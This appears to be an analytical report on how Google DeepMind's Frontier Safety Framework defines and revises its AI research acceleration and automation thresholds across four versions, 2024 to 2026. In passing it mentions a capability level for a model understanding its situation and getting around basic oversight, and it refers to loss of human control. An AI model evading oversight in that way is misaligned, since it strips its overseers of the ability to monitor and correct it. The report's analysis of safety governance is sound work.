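# Google DeepMind's capability thresholds for AI research and development, 2024 to 2026

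## The framework and its two thresholds for AI research

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes the *Frontier Safety Framework*, a protocol for finding and guarding against severe risks in its most capable AI models, the Gemini family. The current version is 3.1 (2026). Some of its thresholds concern what a hostile person could do with a model, such as mount a cyber attack, and two concern AI research. A model reaches the lower research threshold, the acceleration level, when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has sped up substantially from its historical pace as a result. It reaches the higher threshold, the automation level, when it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost.

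The lower level, acceleration, is defined by something that has happened, while the higher level, automation, is defined by what a model can do. Read literally, these definitions mean a model could reach the automation level without reaching the acceleration level if nobody had yet used it for AI research.

Google's concern is not faster research in itself but that such abilities could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". Whoever controls a model like this could use it to build still more powerful ones, perhaps before anyone has learned to govern the last. Google also has a practical reason to set the thresholds early. It wants stronger protection at both levels for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), but it concedes that the strongest protection would slow its own work, so it needs a rule for when to apply it. On the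 five-step scale of the research organisation RAND, Google recommends security level 3 for the acceleration level and level 4 for the automation level.

### From test to response

The glossary to version 3.1 defines a frontier model as a model with broad abilities, trained on a large data set, whose general capabilities come near or exceed those of Google's other models. The comparison excludes other companies' models. Several releases can count as one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, which affects how often Google tests. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier judgment that the risk was acceptable.

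The thresholds are called critical capability levels, or CCLs. A CCL is a capability level at which, without mitigation, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To define one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimum set of abilities the model would need to do so. CCLs are not forecasts of harm. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google added that it had chosen the levels conservatively and that it was "not clear to what extent CCLs might translate to harm" in the real world.

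A CCL marks a change in the kind of argument Google must make. Google accepts the risk of a model below the CCL on the grounds that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause severe harm. For a model above it, Google must make a safety case, which is an assessable argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Google runs early warning evaluations, which are built around the routes to harm and meant to show how close a model is to a CCL before it gets there. The testers try to give the model suitable scaffolding (software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks) and computing power, because a model without these may look weaker than the systems people will later build with it. For the two AI research levels, Google may also consider what it knows about the pace of its own research.

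Google sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level (CCL), at the point from which a model might reach the CCL before the next assessment. Models improve between assessments, so an alert set at the CCL itself could come too late.

In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google aimed to test its models each time their effective compute had grown sixfold. Effective compute is a measure that combines the computing power used in training with model size, data and better algorithms. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The company also committed to designing tests that would flag a model before its effective compute came within a factor of six of the level needed to reach the CCL.

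As an invented example, suppose a model would reach a CCL at 60 units of effective compute. The tests must then flag any model above 10 units. If Google tests at 2, 12 and 72 units, the test at 12 flags the model before it reaches the CCL. This works from any starting point, because tests spaced a factor of six apart always include one between 10 and 60 units. Google set a similar rule for fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run, with three months in place of the factor of six.

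All of this depends on the tests being as sensitive as Google hoped, which is hard to achieve. After version 1.0, Google also replaced the fixed spacing between tests with judgment. In version 2.0, it promised only to test "regularly", and to test more often or move the alert threshold if progress was using up the safety margin.

In version 2.0, Google also replaced the term "pass" condition with "alert threshold". The new term is much harder to misread, because under version 1.0 a model that "passed" its evaluations had given cause for concern.

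When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how near it is to the CCL and what risk it poses, with outside experts if needed. The model may not have reached the CCL. Under version 3.1, Google uses this assessment to draw up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards for the model's weights or for how people can use it, but if the model is far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may consist of resetting the alert threshold.

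### Four versions of the wording

Google DeepMind's *frontier safety* page lists four dated versions of the framework. Google published version 1.0 on 17 May 2024, with autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research and development (ML R&D) as its risk domains. Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025 and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber attacks, ML R&D and, as an exploratory topic, deceptive alignment. Google published version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 22 September 2025. It added harmful manipulation, gave ML R&D its own section and kept an exploratory section on misalignment. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, merged ML R&D and misalignment into one domain and introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs), a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe.

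Both AI research levels have been in the framework from the start, under changing names.

| | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration level: official name | Machine Learning R&D level 1 | Machine Learning R&D uplift level 1 | ML R&D acceleration level 1 | As in 3.0 |
| Acceleration level: key wording | "could significantly accelerate AI research at a cutting-edge lab if deployed widely" | "can or has been used to accelerate AI development" | "has been used to accelerate AI development" | As in 3.0 |
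| Acceleration level: multiple | 3x, as an example | 2x, as an example | None | None |
| Acceleration level: baseline | None stated | "2020-2024 rates" | "historical rates" | As in 3.0 |
| Automation level: official name | Machine Learning R&D level 2 | Machine Learning R&D autonomy level 1 | ML R&D automation level 1 | As in 3.0 |
| Automation level: key wording | "could fully automate the AI R&D pipeline" | "can fully automate the AI R&D pipeline" | "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" | As in 3.0 |
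| Automation level: cost condition | "at a fraction of human labor costs" | "at a competitive cost", against "humans augmented by AI tools" | "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" | As in 3.0 |

Although both levels have been numbered 1 since version 2.0, Google asks for stronger security at the automation level. They share the number because each now starts its own series. The use of the word "autonomy" has also changed. In version 1.0 it named a separate risk domain with its own level 1. In version 2.0 Google dropped that domain and used the word in the name of the automation level. An "autonomy level 1" in a 2024 document is therefore a different threshold from the "Machine Learning R&D autonomy level 1" of 2025.

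Google rewrote both definitions between versions 1.0 and 2.0. Version 1.0 defined the acceleration level by what a model could do, if widely deployed, for research at a leading laboratory, or by comparable gains at other research groups. Version 2.0 refers to AI progress in general, uses 2020 to 2024 as the baseline, and counts a model's past use as well as its ability. For the automation level, Google kept the phrase "AI R&D pipeline" but changed the cost condition. It also removed a remark that full automation might bring hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities, meaning growth whose rate keeps increasing.

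Version 3.0 went further. Google removed the multiple, the named years and the words "can or" from the acceleration level, so that it covered only models that someone had already used to speed up AI development. In the automation level, it replaced the pipeline with the work of any team at Google that is trying to improve AI capabilities. Google DeepMind (2025) summarized its CCL revisions by saying that it had "sharpened" the definitions.

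That seems fair for the automation level. A research team at Google is an identifiable group of people with a budget, and it is easier to say whether a model could replace one than whether it could run a "pipeline". The claim is harder to accept for the acceleration level, which lost the only figure and the only dates it had. Google could answer that the figure never committed it to anything, and that a speed-up that has happened is more definite than one that might. Even so, outsiders no longer have the hint that version 2.0 gave about how much faster counts as "substantially" faster.

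Version 3.1 did not change the wording of either level's definition. Its change log lists six other changes, including the new lower tier and the merged domain. Verdicts on Gemini models under versions 3.0 and 3.1 therefore refer to the same two definitions, though some of the surrounding rules differ.

In version 1.0, Google gave 3x as an example of a large speed-up in algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in how much capability a given amount of computing power yields. In version 2.0, it gave 2x as an example of a large speed-up in AI progress as a whole. Google introduced both figures with "e.g.", so neither was a cut-off, and a model that made research 1.9 times as fast could still have reached the version 2.0 threshold. Because the two figures multiply different things, the fall from 3x to 2x does not by itself show that Google lowered the threshold. Google withdrew the 2x example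 in September 2025, so it is no longer correct to cite 2x as the company's threshold.

### The version in force in October 2026

Gemini 4 Argon is the latest Gemini model with a published safety report, and that report helps show which version of the framework Google now applies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate headings for CCL and TCL assessments. It also covers ML R&D risks in the same chapter as loss of human control over AI, which fits the merged domain of version 3.1.

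The newsletter writer thezvi reproduces part of the report's summary in *Gemini 4 Argon*. In that excerpt, Google says it cannot rule out that Argon, without mitigations, is approaching the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" TCL, which concerns a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around basic oversight. Google created that level in version 3.1, so the Argon assessment must rest on that version or a newer one.

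Version 3.1 is very probably the version in force, so the wording in the right-hand column of the table applies to Argon. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported on 23 September that version 3.1 was still the newest edition on Google DeepMind's list. A newer version would have had to appear in the short interval between that date and the Argon report, and the report's headings give no sign of one.

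## How much faster AI progress must become

A model reaches the acceleration level only if AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rates. Applying that test requires deciding what counts as progress, whose progress to measure, which past years to compare it with, and how large a gain is enough. Google used examples to answer some of these questions in versions 1.0 and 2.0, then removed most of that guidance in version 3.0.

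### Algorithms alone, or AI as a whole

Google's 3x example in version 1.0 covered only algorithmic progress and left out the other main source of progress, more computing power. If a laboratory tripled its rate of algorithmic progress and kept adding chips at the old rate, its models would improve faster, but less than three times as fast.

The 2x example in version 2.0 was about "AI progress", which presumably includes gains from both algorithms and hardware, but Google did not define the phrase or say how to measure it. The closest thing to a common scale in any version of the framework is effective compute, which Google once used to space out its tests. Google never used it to define the acceleration level, but it is useful for comparing the 3x and 2x examples because it measures gains from algorithms and hardware in the same units.

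Effective compute grows by multiplication. If it grows 15-fold in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years' growth into one. That is 15 times 15, or 225-fold, rather than 30-fold. Doubling the pace doubles the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

### Whether 2x is a lower bar than 3x

Comparing the two examples requires knowing how fast computing power and algorithmic efficiency normally grow, but Google gives no figures for either. For computing power, Sevilla and Roldán (2024) give an estimate in their title, *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*. For efficiency, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of a little under 3x a year. Their 95% confidence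 interval is wide, at roughly 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to gains of 5.3x to 1.8x a year.

This calculation is an illustration, not Google's stated reasoning. If computing power grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x. In natural logarithms, computing power contributes 1.61 and efficiency contributes 1.10, for a total of 2.71. If a model tripled the pace of algorithmic progress while computing power kept growing at the same rate, efficiency would contribute 3.30 and the total would rise to 4.91. AI progress as a whole would then be about 1.8 times as fast (4.91 divided by 2.71).

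Doubling the overall pace means raising the total from 2.71 to 5.42. Computing power still contributes 1.61, so efficiency has to supply the remaining 3.81, about 3.5 times its normal contribution. A model that only just matched Google's 3x example would therefore have fallen slightly short of the 2x example that replaced it.

Let $s$ be the share of total growth (in logarithms) that comes from algorithms, and let $k$ be the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress. The overall pace then rises by a factor of $1 + s(k - 1)$. With $k = 3$ this is $1 + 2s$, which equals 2 only when $s$ is one half, so the 3x and 2x examples mark the same point if algorithms and computing power contribute equally to progress. The 2x example is harder to reach than the 3x example if algorithms contribute less than half, and easier if they contribute more.

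The table varies the less certain of the two growth rates and holds growth in computing power at 5x a year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Algorithms' share of total growth | Overall speed-up if the algorithmic pace triples | Algorithmic speed-up needed to double the overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 27% | 1.5x | 4.7x |
| 3x | 41% | 1.8x | 3.5x |
| 5x | 50% | 2.0x | 3.0x |
| 6x | 53% | 2.05x | 2.9x |

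If computing power grows 4x a year and efficiency 3x, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress makes overall progress about 1.9x faster. Google's two examples are close over most of this range, and a gap between 1.8x and 2x hardly matters because Google introduced both with "e.g." They differ much only at the slow end, where efficiency grows 1.8x a year and the 2x example is clearly more demanding. The change of number therefore gives little support to the claim that Google lowered its threshold in February 2025.

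This result depends on a few simplifications. It holds growth in computing power fixed, although AI might also help engineers design better chips or run data centres more efficiently. Those gains would count towards "AI progress" but not algorithmic progress, so a model could reach the 2x example with less algorithmic progress than the table suggests. The calculation also treats effective compute as AI progress. Measuring progress by what models can do, such as the length of the tasks they complete, might give quite different multiples.

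It is not known whether Google did a calculation like this. In the footnotes to version 2.0, Google said it had removed the autonomy domain because its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk, and it gave a reason for replacing its graded deployment levels with a single process. It gave no reason for moving from 3x to 2x, or from algorithmic progress to AI progress. Its closest explanation was a general remark that it had updated its capability levels and the "underlying threat models", meaning its accounts of how harm could come about.

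### Whose progress counts

The change in whose progress counts may matter more than the change in the size of the required speed-up. Under version 1.0, a speed-up at one leading laboratory was enough to reach the threshold. Google has since referred only to "AI progress", without saying whether it means progress at Google or across the field.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose one laboratory produces a fifth of the field's algorithmic progress, and a new model triples that laboratory's algorithmic pace while everyone else carries on as before. The field's algorithmic pace rises by a factor of 1.4. With the growth rates used above (5x for computing power and 3x for efficiency), the field's overall pace rises by a factor of about 1.16. The laboratory's own overall pace has meanwhile gone up 1.8 times. A model like this matches the version 1.0 example exactly, and it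 comes fairly close to the version 2.0 example if "AI progress" means the laboratory's own. If the phrase means the whole field, the model is nowhere near. (The example is unkind to the field, since discoveries leak and rivals copy them, but it would take a lot of copying to close the gap.)

Google's wording supports both readings. In version 3.0, Google defined the automation level in terms of researchers "at Google" but put no such limit on the acceleration level, which suggests it meant something wider than progress at Google. However, Google may draw on the pace of its own research when it judges either level. It argued in version 3.0 that outsiders may work much harder than Google to draw dangerous abilities out of a model in other domains, but that no one is likely to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does. If Google's own experience is the best evidence, it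 is natural to look at Google's own pace.

The harms Google has in mind also leave unclear whose progress should be measured. If a thief took a model's weights, the relevant measure would be how much the model could speed up the thief's own research. If the worry is that society cannot adapt to new AI systems quickly enough, the pace of the whole field matters more.

The phrase seems better read as referring to Google's own progress, because Google can measure its own research but can only guess at what happens inside other companies. This reading is also more cautious, since a speed-up would normally appear at the laboratory using the model before appearing across the field. However, the definition does not require Google to read it this way.

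### What to compare with

The natural comparison under version 1.0 is between a laboratory with the model and the same laboratory without it, while version 2.0 and later versions compare progress with the past. The two comparisons can give very different results if progress would have slowed down without the model.

Suppose that good ideas become harder to find, or chips harder to buy, and that without AI help progress would slow to 60% of its old rate. A model that doubles that pace would bring it to 120% of the old rate, which few people would call a substantial acceleration. Because Google's later wording compares progress with the past, it excludes a model that does a great deal of research but only keeps progress going at about its usual speed. This makes sense if the danger is a world changing faster than institutions can follow, but less sense if the danger is theft, since the thief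 gets a model that doubles the pace of research regardless of the historical trend.

Conversely, progress might speed up because companies spend far more on chips, with AI contributing little. The definition excludes such cases by requiring that the use of AI caused the acceleration, which can be hard to prove.

In version 2.0, Google specified the baseline period as 2020 to 2024, the five calendar years before it published the document. That period began almost three years before the release of ChatGPT. Anyone could try to estimate the rate of progress over those years and compare later years with it. Google later replaced the dates with "historical rates", without stating when the historical period begins or ends.

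If the history ends at the present, the baseline rises as progress speeds up, because it includes each faster year when Google judges the next. Suppose the pace of AI progress was steady from 2020 to 2024 and then rose by 20% every year, entirely because of AI. The table uses invented numbers to compare each later year with 2020 to 2024 and with the average of the five years before it.

| Year | Pace compared with 2020 to 2024 | Pace compared with the previous five years |
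|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 2028 | 2.1x | 1.6x |
| 2030 | 3.0x | 1.7x |
| 2034 | 6.2x | 1.7x |

Progress passes the 2x mark in 2028 when measured against the fixed period. Against the moving period, the multiple levels off at about 1.7x and would stay there for as long as the 20% yearly rise continued, even though AI in 2034 is advancing more than six times as fast as it did in the early 2020s. A sudden jump would show up under either method, but a moving baseline can hide a gradual acceleration in which each new model adds a little to the pace and none adds enough to stand out.

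There is no evidence that Google uses a moving average, and "historical rates" could mean other things. The term could include years well before 2020. If progress was slower then, the threshold would be easier to reach than it was under version 2.0. The term could also mean the rates before AI contributed to its own development, which would be a sensible fixed baseline.

Google did adopt a fixed baseline for misuse. In version 2.0, it had measured one of its cyber attack thresholds against "2024 AI technology and tooling". In version 3.0, it stated in a footnote that it would measure the extra harm at all misuse levels against a world without generative AI, a baseline that will not change as AI improves. The footnote does not cover AI research, which Google moved out of the misuse category in the same version. That version also removed the AI research baseline that was tied to a date. Google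 added a glossary in version 3.1 with entries for terms such as "alert thresholds" and "material capability increases", but did not define "historical rates" or what makes an acceleration substantial.

There is a case for letting the baseline move. People and institutions adapt, so a pace that would have overwhelmed regulators in 2022 might be manageable in 2030 if they have had years to get used to it. The threshold could also stop distinguishing between models if the baseline stayed at 2020 to 2024. Once AI had permanently doubled the pace of progress, every later model that sustained that pace might cross the threshold.

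The second point seems weak, because the threshold exists to trigger protection. If AI research has permanently sped up, the models responsible remain worth stealing, and Google would presumably want to keep guarding them. The first point is better, but it does not fit well with how Google has described the danger. In version 2.0, Google wrote of accelerating AI progress to "potentially destabilizing levels". Google's announcement of version 3.0, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), used the same phrase. AI progress can reach such a level gradually, for example by speeding up 20% a year.

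### "Substantially" without a number

Without the 2x example, a critic could call a 1.3x speed-up substantial and Google could require 3x, and both readings would fit the definition. Removing the example could therefore lower the threshold as easily as raise it. Either way, the decision stays with Google, which would have to tighten security and write a safety case if it decided that a model had crossed the threshold.

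Google acknowledges in versions 3.0 and 3.1 that its risk assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. A newsletter review of the current version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. This objection is especially strong for the acceleration level, because some of the best evidence would be Google's own record of how quickly its research is moving, most of which outsiders cannot see.

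The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI and other powerful technologies, compared several companies' frameworks with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By its account, the code requires signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for the risks they will accept. The institute found that most of the industry's thresholds were qualitative, but that the most advanced AI research thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI were more quantitative. It named no such exception for Google, whose acceleration level it summarized as models substantially accelerating AI progress "beyond historical rates".

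Still, there are decent reasons to leave the number out. There is no agreed measure of AI progress, and a multiple means little until a measure is chosen. In the first table above, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress made overall progress anywhere from 1.5 to 2.05 times as fast, depending on a growth rate that researchers know only roughly. If Google had made 2x a firm cut-off, it could have spent months arguing over whether the true figure was 1.8 or 2.1, when the answer depended mostly on its choice of method. A company under commercial pressure might also choose the method that kept it below the cut-off.

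A threshold can be numerical without being meaningful. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the most numerical thresholds in the Future of Life Institute's comparison. One required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and another required them to be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. The institute criticized xAI for not tying these figures to any specific way that harm could occur, or to any specific safeguards. Google's 2x threshold had a milder form of the same weakness. Google recommended a level of security for it, but never explained why doubling the pace of progress would be dangerous when, say, a 1.5x speed-up would not.

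Google may also have been following a general policy of removing multiples from its thresholds. The only other multiple in version 2.0 was in the cyber threshold mentioned earlier. A model reached that threshold if it cut the cost or resources needed for a major attack by "an order of magnitude or more" (at least tenfold). Google removed this figure in version 3.0 as well. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the sharpened definitions were meant to identify the threats that call for the strictest governance and safeguards, which fits with a move from technical multiples towards severity of harm.

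Google replaced the tenfold saving in the cyber threshold with a different standard. It now asks whether the model gives enough help with major attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This standard may seem vague, but it refers to what Google wants to prevent. For the acceleration level, Google deleted the 2x without replacing it. A comparable revision would have tied the speed-up to its consequences, perhaps by asking whether AI progress had become too fast for safety testing or government oversight to keep up. Google could have based such a test on version 2.0, which listed keeping "safety measures and social institutions" able to adapt among the problems Google was still working on.

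Google does not explain in any version of the framework why it removed the 2x or the dates. The list of past versions in 3.0 has no notes on what changed. Flynn and colleagues do not mention either deletion in their post, and Google does not mention them in the short note it added to the post when it released version 3.1.

The arguments for vagueness also apply to only half of what Google removed. They have some force against a precise multiple, though Google had already addressed most of them by putting "e.g." before the 2x. But none of them is a reason to remove the dates. Any measure of progress can be applied to the years 2020 to 2024, and naming those years doesn't commit Google to a particular figure, so Google could restore them and leave "substantially" as vague as it is now.

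## What counts as evidence that AI caused the speed-up

Even if Google settled on a measure and a baseline, and AI progress was found to have doubled, the acceleration level would still require a link between the doubling and the use of a model. Google has changed the required link twice, each time by changing the verb in the definition.

### From "could" to "has been used"

Under version 1.0, a model reached the level if it "could" greatly speed up research at a leading laboratory "if deployed widely". Evaluators applying this definition test the model, then forecast what would happen if researchers used it widely. Google said in a footnote that a model's capabilities included anything it could do after "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding. A model that was useless for research when tested could therefore reach the level if Google could reasonably foresee changes that would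 make it capable enough.

Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, so either a forecast that the model could do this or a record that it had would count as evidence. Under version 3.0, a forecast was no longer enough, and version 3.1 did not change this.

| Invented case | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests suggest a new model would triple the pace of AI research, but nobody has used it yet | Reached | Reached | Not reached |
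| Researchers have used a model for a year, and it has tripled the pace | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| Researchers use a model every day, but the pace has tripled only because their company bought more chips | Not shown | Not shown | Not reached |

The newer wording fits poorly with Google's practice of defining each CCL as a minimum set of abilities, because it depends on what a model has already been used to do. If Google used one copy of a model in its laboratories and kept an identical copy locked away, both would have the same abilities, but only the first would have sped up research. In the glossary to version 3.1, Google also describes early warning evaluations as "the most direct evidence" of whether a model has reached a threshold. That can hardly be right for the acceleration level, since no test of a model can show what has already happened to the pace of research.

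Successor models raise another problem. Suppose one Gemini model has reached the acceleration level and Google then trains a better one. The better model has not yet accelerated anything, so under a literal reading of the definition it falls below a threshold that its weaker predecessor has crossed. Google would presumably not read the definition so literally, but it would then be relying on common sense rather than on the text.

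The main objection to the new wording is that a model can meet it only after the acceleration has happened, which is late for a threshold meant to trigger protection. A thief who wants a model for its research ability can steal it as soon as training ends, whether or not Google has used it.

The order of events is awkward inside Google too. Under version 3.1, Google must review the remaining risk before any "high-risk internal deployment" of a model that has reached one of the thresholds in this domain, and the glossary gives automating AI research as an example of such a deployment. If the model has reached a CCL, the review must include a safety case. But a model reaches the acceleration level only once researchers have used it and their work has sped up. The deployment comes first, and the duty to write a safety case for it comes afterwards. (A model that had already reached the stealth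 and situational awareness TCL would get a review earlier, though that review is about whether the model might undermine human control.)

Version 3.0 partly remedied this. In its outline of the assessment process, Google committed to determining whether a model "has met or will meet a CCL", so an assessor could act on a forecast even where the definition required a record. The corresponding part of version 3.1 does not include the words "will meet".

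Google did gain something from the change, because people can check a record of what has happened for errors. A forecast that a model "could" transform research is easy to make, hard to refute, and easy for a company to dismiss. The gap between "can" and "has" may also be only a few months for a company that uses every new model in its own research as soon as it can.

### Whether the alert threshold gives enough warning

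Google could answer the timing objection by pointing to the alert threshold, which exists to flag a model before it reaches the CCL. The CCL could then safely describe an effect, because Google would have started preparing before the effect arrived. Whether this works depends on what triggers the alert.

In version 2.0, Google set its alert thresholds by early warning evaluations, which test what a model can do. Using those results as evidence of a speed-up requires a forecast, which Google later took out of the definition. The tests would answer the objection if their scores predicted later speed-ups well, but they predict them only loosely. In version 3.0, Google wrote that it expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". A model might therefore score very well for a year while nobody has built the systems that would make it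 useful, and the test would have given a false alarm. Or the systems might arrive later and speed up research with a model that Google had already tested and cleared. There might then be no alert, because Google repeats a full assessment when a model changes, and here only the systems around it have changed.

A note in versions 3.0 and 3.1 lets Google use its own research record as a source of warning alongside tests, on the grounds that nobody is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. If its researchers have tried for months to speed up their work with a model and failed, someone else with a copy of the model will probably fail too.

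This seems to be the best argument for the words "has been used", because it makes Google's record a fair guide to what a model can do for anyone. But it is little help in judging a model that Google has only just trained. Google might also ration a model's internal use because customers need the same chips, and a disappointing record would then partly reflect the rationing. The note also compares how much effort companies put into AI research in general, when the relevant comparison is how hard they try to do that research with AI. A smaller rival that reorganised all its work around a model could get more out of it than a larger company that had not.

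In version 3.0, Google extended the note to allow the alert threshold to rest on this information "rather than on evaluation scores". The alert and the CCL could then depend on the same kind of evidence, and a small speed-up would warn of a large one.

A warning based on past speed-ups works well if the speed-up is gradual. Suppose, for illustration, that Google sets the alert at a 1.3x speed-up and the CCL at 2x. If AI makes progress 20% faster each year, the pace reaches 1.2x after one year, 1.4x after two, 1.7x after three and 2.1x after four. It passes the alert in the second year and the CCL in the fourth, so Google has about two years to prepare. But if one new model lifts the pace from 1.1x to 2.2x within a few months, the record shows both crossings at almost the same time, and Google gets little warning of the kind of speed-up for which it most needs one.

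In version 3.1, Google replaced the sentence about evaluation scores with a statement that the alert thresholds for all its CCLs "may draw on evaluation results, expert assessments, and other sources of information". The earlier sentence applied only to AI research, and its phrase "rather than" plainly allowed Google to do without test scores. The new wording is milder, since "draw on" suggests combining several kinds of evidence, but "may" does not oblige Google to include a test. Under both versions, an alert for the acceleration level could rest entirely on Google's own research record.

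The size of the margin has also become less definite. Version 1.0 set it at a factor of six in effective compute, while the glossary to version 3.1 puts alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than the CCLs. A narrow margin may be enough for a test that Google can run in a few days, but it gives less protection when an effect takes months to measure, because some of the margin will be gone before anyone knows that a model has reached the alert threshold.

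In version 3.1, the only TCL in the AI research domain concerns stealth and situational awareness. No TCL provides an earlier warning for a model that has made AI progress, say, 1.3 times as fast.

So the alert threshold only partly addresses the objection. It can give real warning if Google includes good tests of ability and sets a generous margin, but the framework allows both without requiring them.

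### A hard case: the Epoch index

Some public evidence suggests that the pace of AI progress has nearly doubled. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Does this speed-up mean that some model has reached the acceleration level?

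A 90% increase is a 1.9x speed-up, very close to the 2x example in version 2.0. But Google's baseline then was 2020 to 2024, and the last nine months of that period came after the change Epoch found. If the earlier pace of a little under 8 points a year had held from 2020 until the change, the five-year average would be about 9 points a year. Against that baseline, 15 points a year is a speed-up of roughly 1.7x, which might still count as substantial. Under version 3.0, whether a rise of this size qualifies depends on what Google means by "historical rates", but it would be a serious candidate there too.

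Both versions require AI to be the cause of the acceleration. The index does not measure cause, so it cannot show on its own that a model has reached the level under either wording. Under version 2.0, Google could also have reached a positive verdict by finding that a model "can" produce such an acceleration. That finding would have required tests of the model rather than a trend across the field, and Google would not have had to show that AI caused any past acceleration. Version 3.0 requires evidence of both the trend and its causal link to AI.

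A speed-up could have at least two causes other than AI assistance. One is new training methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) to reason at length before it answers, and other companies soon followed. A discovery like this can raise the pace of progress for years even if people made it without help from AI. The other is computing power, but only if it grew faster than before or companies used it better. Companies' use of chips was already growing rapidly before 2024, so the earlier pace of progress already reflects that growth.

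Timing offers a rough way to tell these explanations apart. Epoch's figures look more like a single step up in pace than the continuing acceleration we would expect if improving AI assistance were the main cause. The best score on its index rose from 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. Another Epoch estimate, with data to the start of September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The index kept rising at much the same rate over those two years, even though AI tools improved greatly and researchers relied on them far more. This pattern fits a new training method that arrived in 2024 better than a growing contribution from AI.

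This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. AI assistance may have offset a slowdown that would otherwise have come after 2024 as easy gains ran out, so a steady trend could hide a large and growing contribution from AI. That contribution would not count under Google's wording since version 2.0, which compares progress with the past.

Google could get better evidence than a public index provides by giving a new model to some randomly chosen research teams, withholding it from others for a few months, and comparing what the teams achieve. This would be expensive, and the results would need careful interpretation. Discoveries made with the model would spread to the teams without it, making the model look less useful than it is. Teams with the model might also run more experiments and take computing power from the others, making it look more useful than it is. Even so, the comparison would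 test causation directly, which a rising trend cannot do. Google could also estimate how much of the change in pace came from faster growth in computing power, how much came from methods that people found unaided, and how much remains.

Suppose the exercise showed a speed-up of 1.9x, of which AI alone would have produced 1.2x. The definition of the acceleration level requires that the use of the model resulted in a substantial acceleration, so the natural reading is that the 1.2x has to be substantial by itself. On a looser reading, the whole 1.9x would count because AI contributed to it. Google does not say which reading applies.

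Epoch's index follows the best model from any company, while Google's framework applies to Google's models. Even if AI were proven to have doubled the pace of the whole field, Google would still have to work out how much of that was due to Gemini.

The index also gives some idea of how long it can take to identify a change. Epoch used data up to December 2025 to estimate that a change occurred in April 2024, about 20 months earlier. A company tracking its own experiments weekly should notice a change sooner, but it would still need time to distinguish a trend from noise, and more time to explain it.

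### Why more AI activity does not mean faster progress

The share of work that AI does does not by itself show the acceleration that the definition describes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, with engineers reviewing and accepting it. Google has since put the share at 50%, and then at 75%, about three times the 2024 figure.

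But these figures measure who or what writes the code, not how much faster the work gets done. Coding is also only part of AI research. Researchers choose questions, wait for chips, run experiments and interpret the results. If coding takes a share $c$ of a research project's time and AI removes a share $a$ of that coding time, the project runs $1/(1 - ca)$ times as fast. The table assumes, generously, that AI-written code takes no human time, not even for review. The shares of time spent on coding are invented.

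| Share of code written by AI | Speed-up if coding is 20% of the time | Speed-up if coding is 30% | Speed-up if coding is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.05x | 1.08x | 1.14x |
| 50% | 1.11x | 1.18x | 1.33x |
| 75% | 1.18x | 1.29x | 1.60x |
| 100% | 1.25x | 1.43x | 2.00x |

If coding takes 30% of the time, going from a quarter of the code to three quarters raises the pace from 1.08x to 1.29x. Even an AI that wrote every line instantly would not double the pace unless coding had taken half of the time to begin with. (The calculation does leave out some benefits. AI can help with the rest of the work, and cheap code may let researchers try ideas that they would once have skipped.)

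Research on ordinary software has also found that AI increases activity more than results. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not increase to match.

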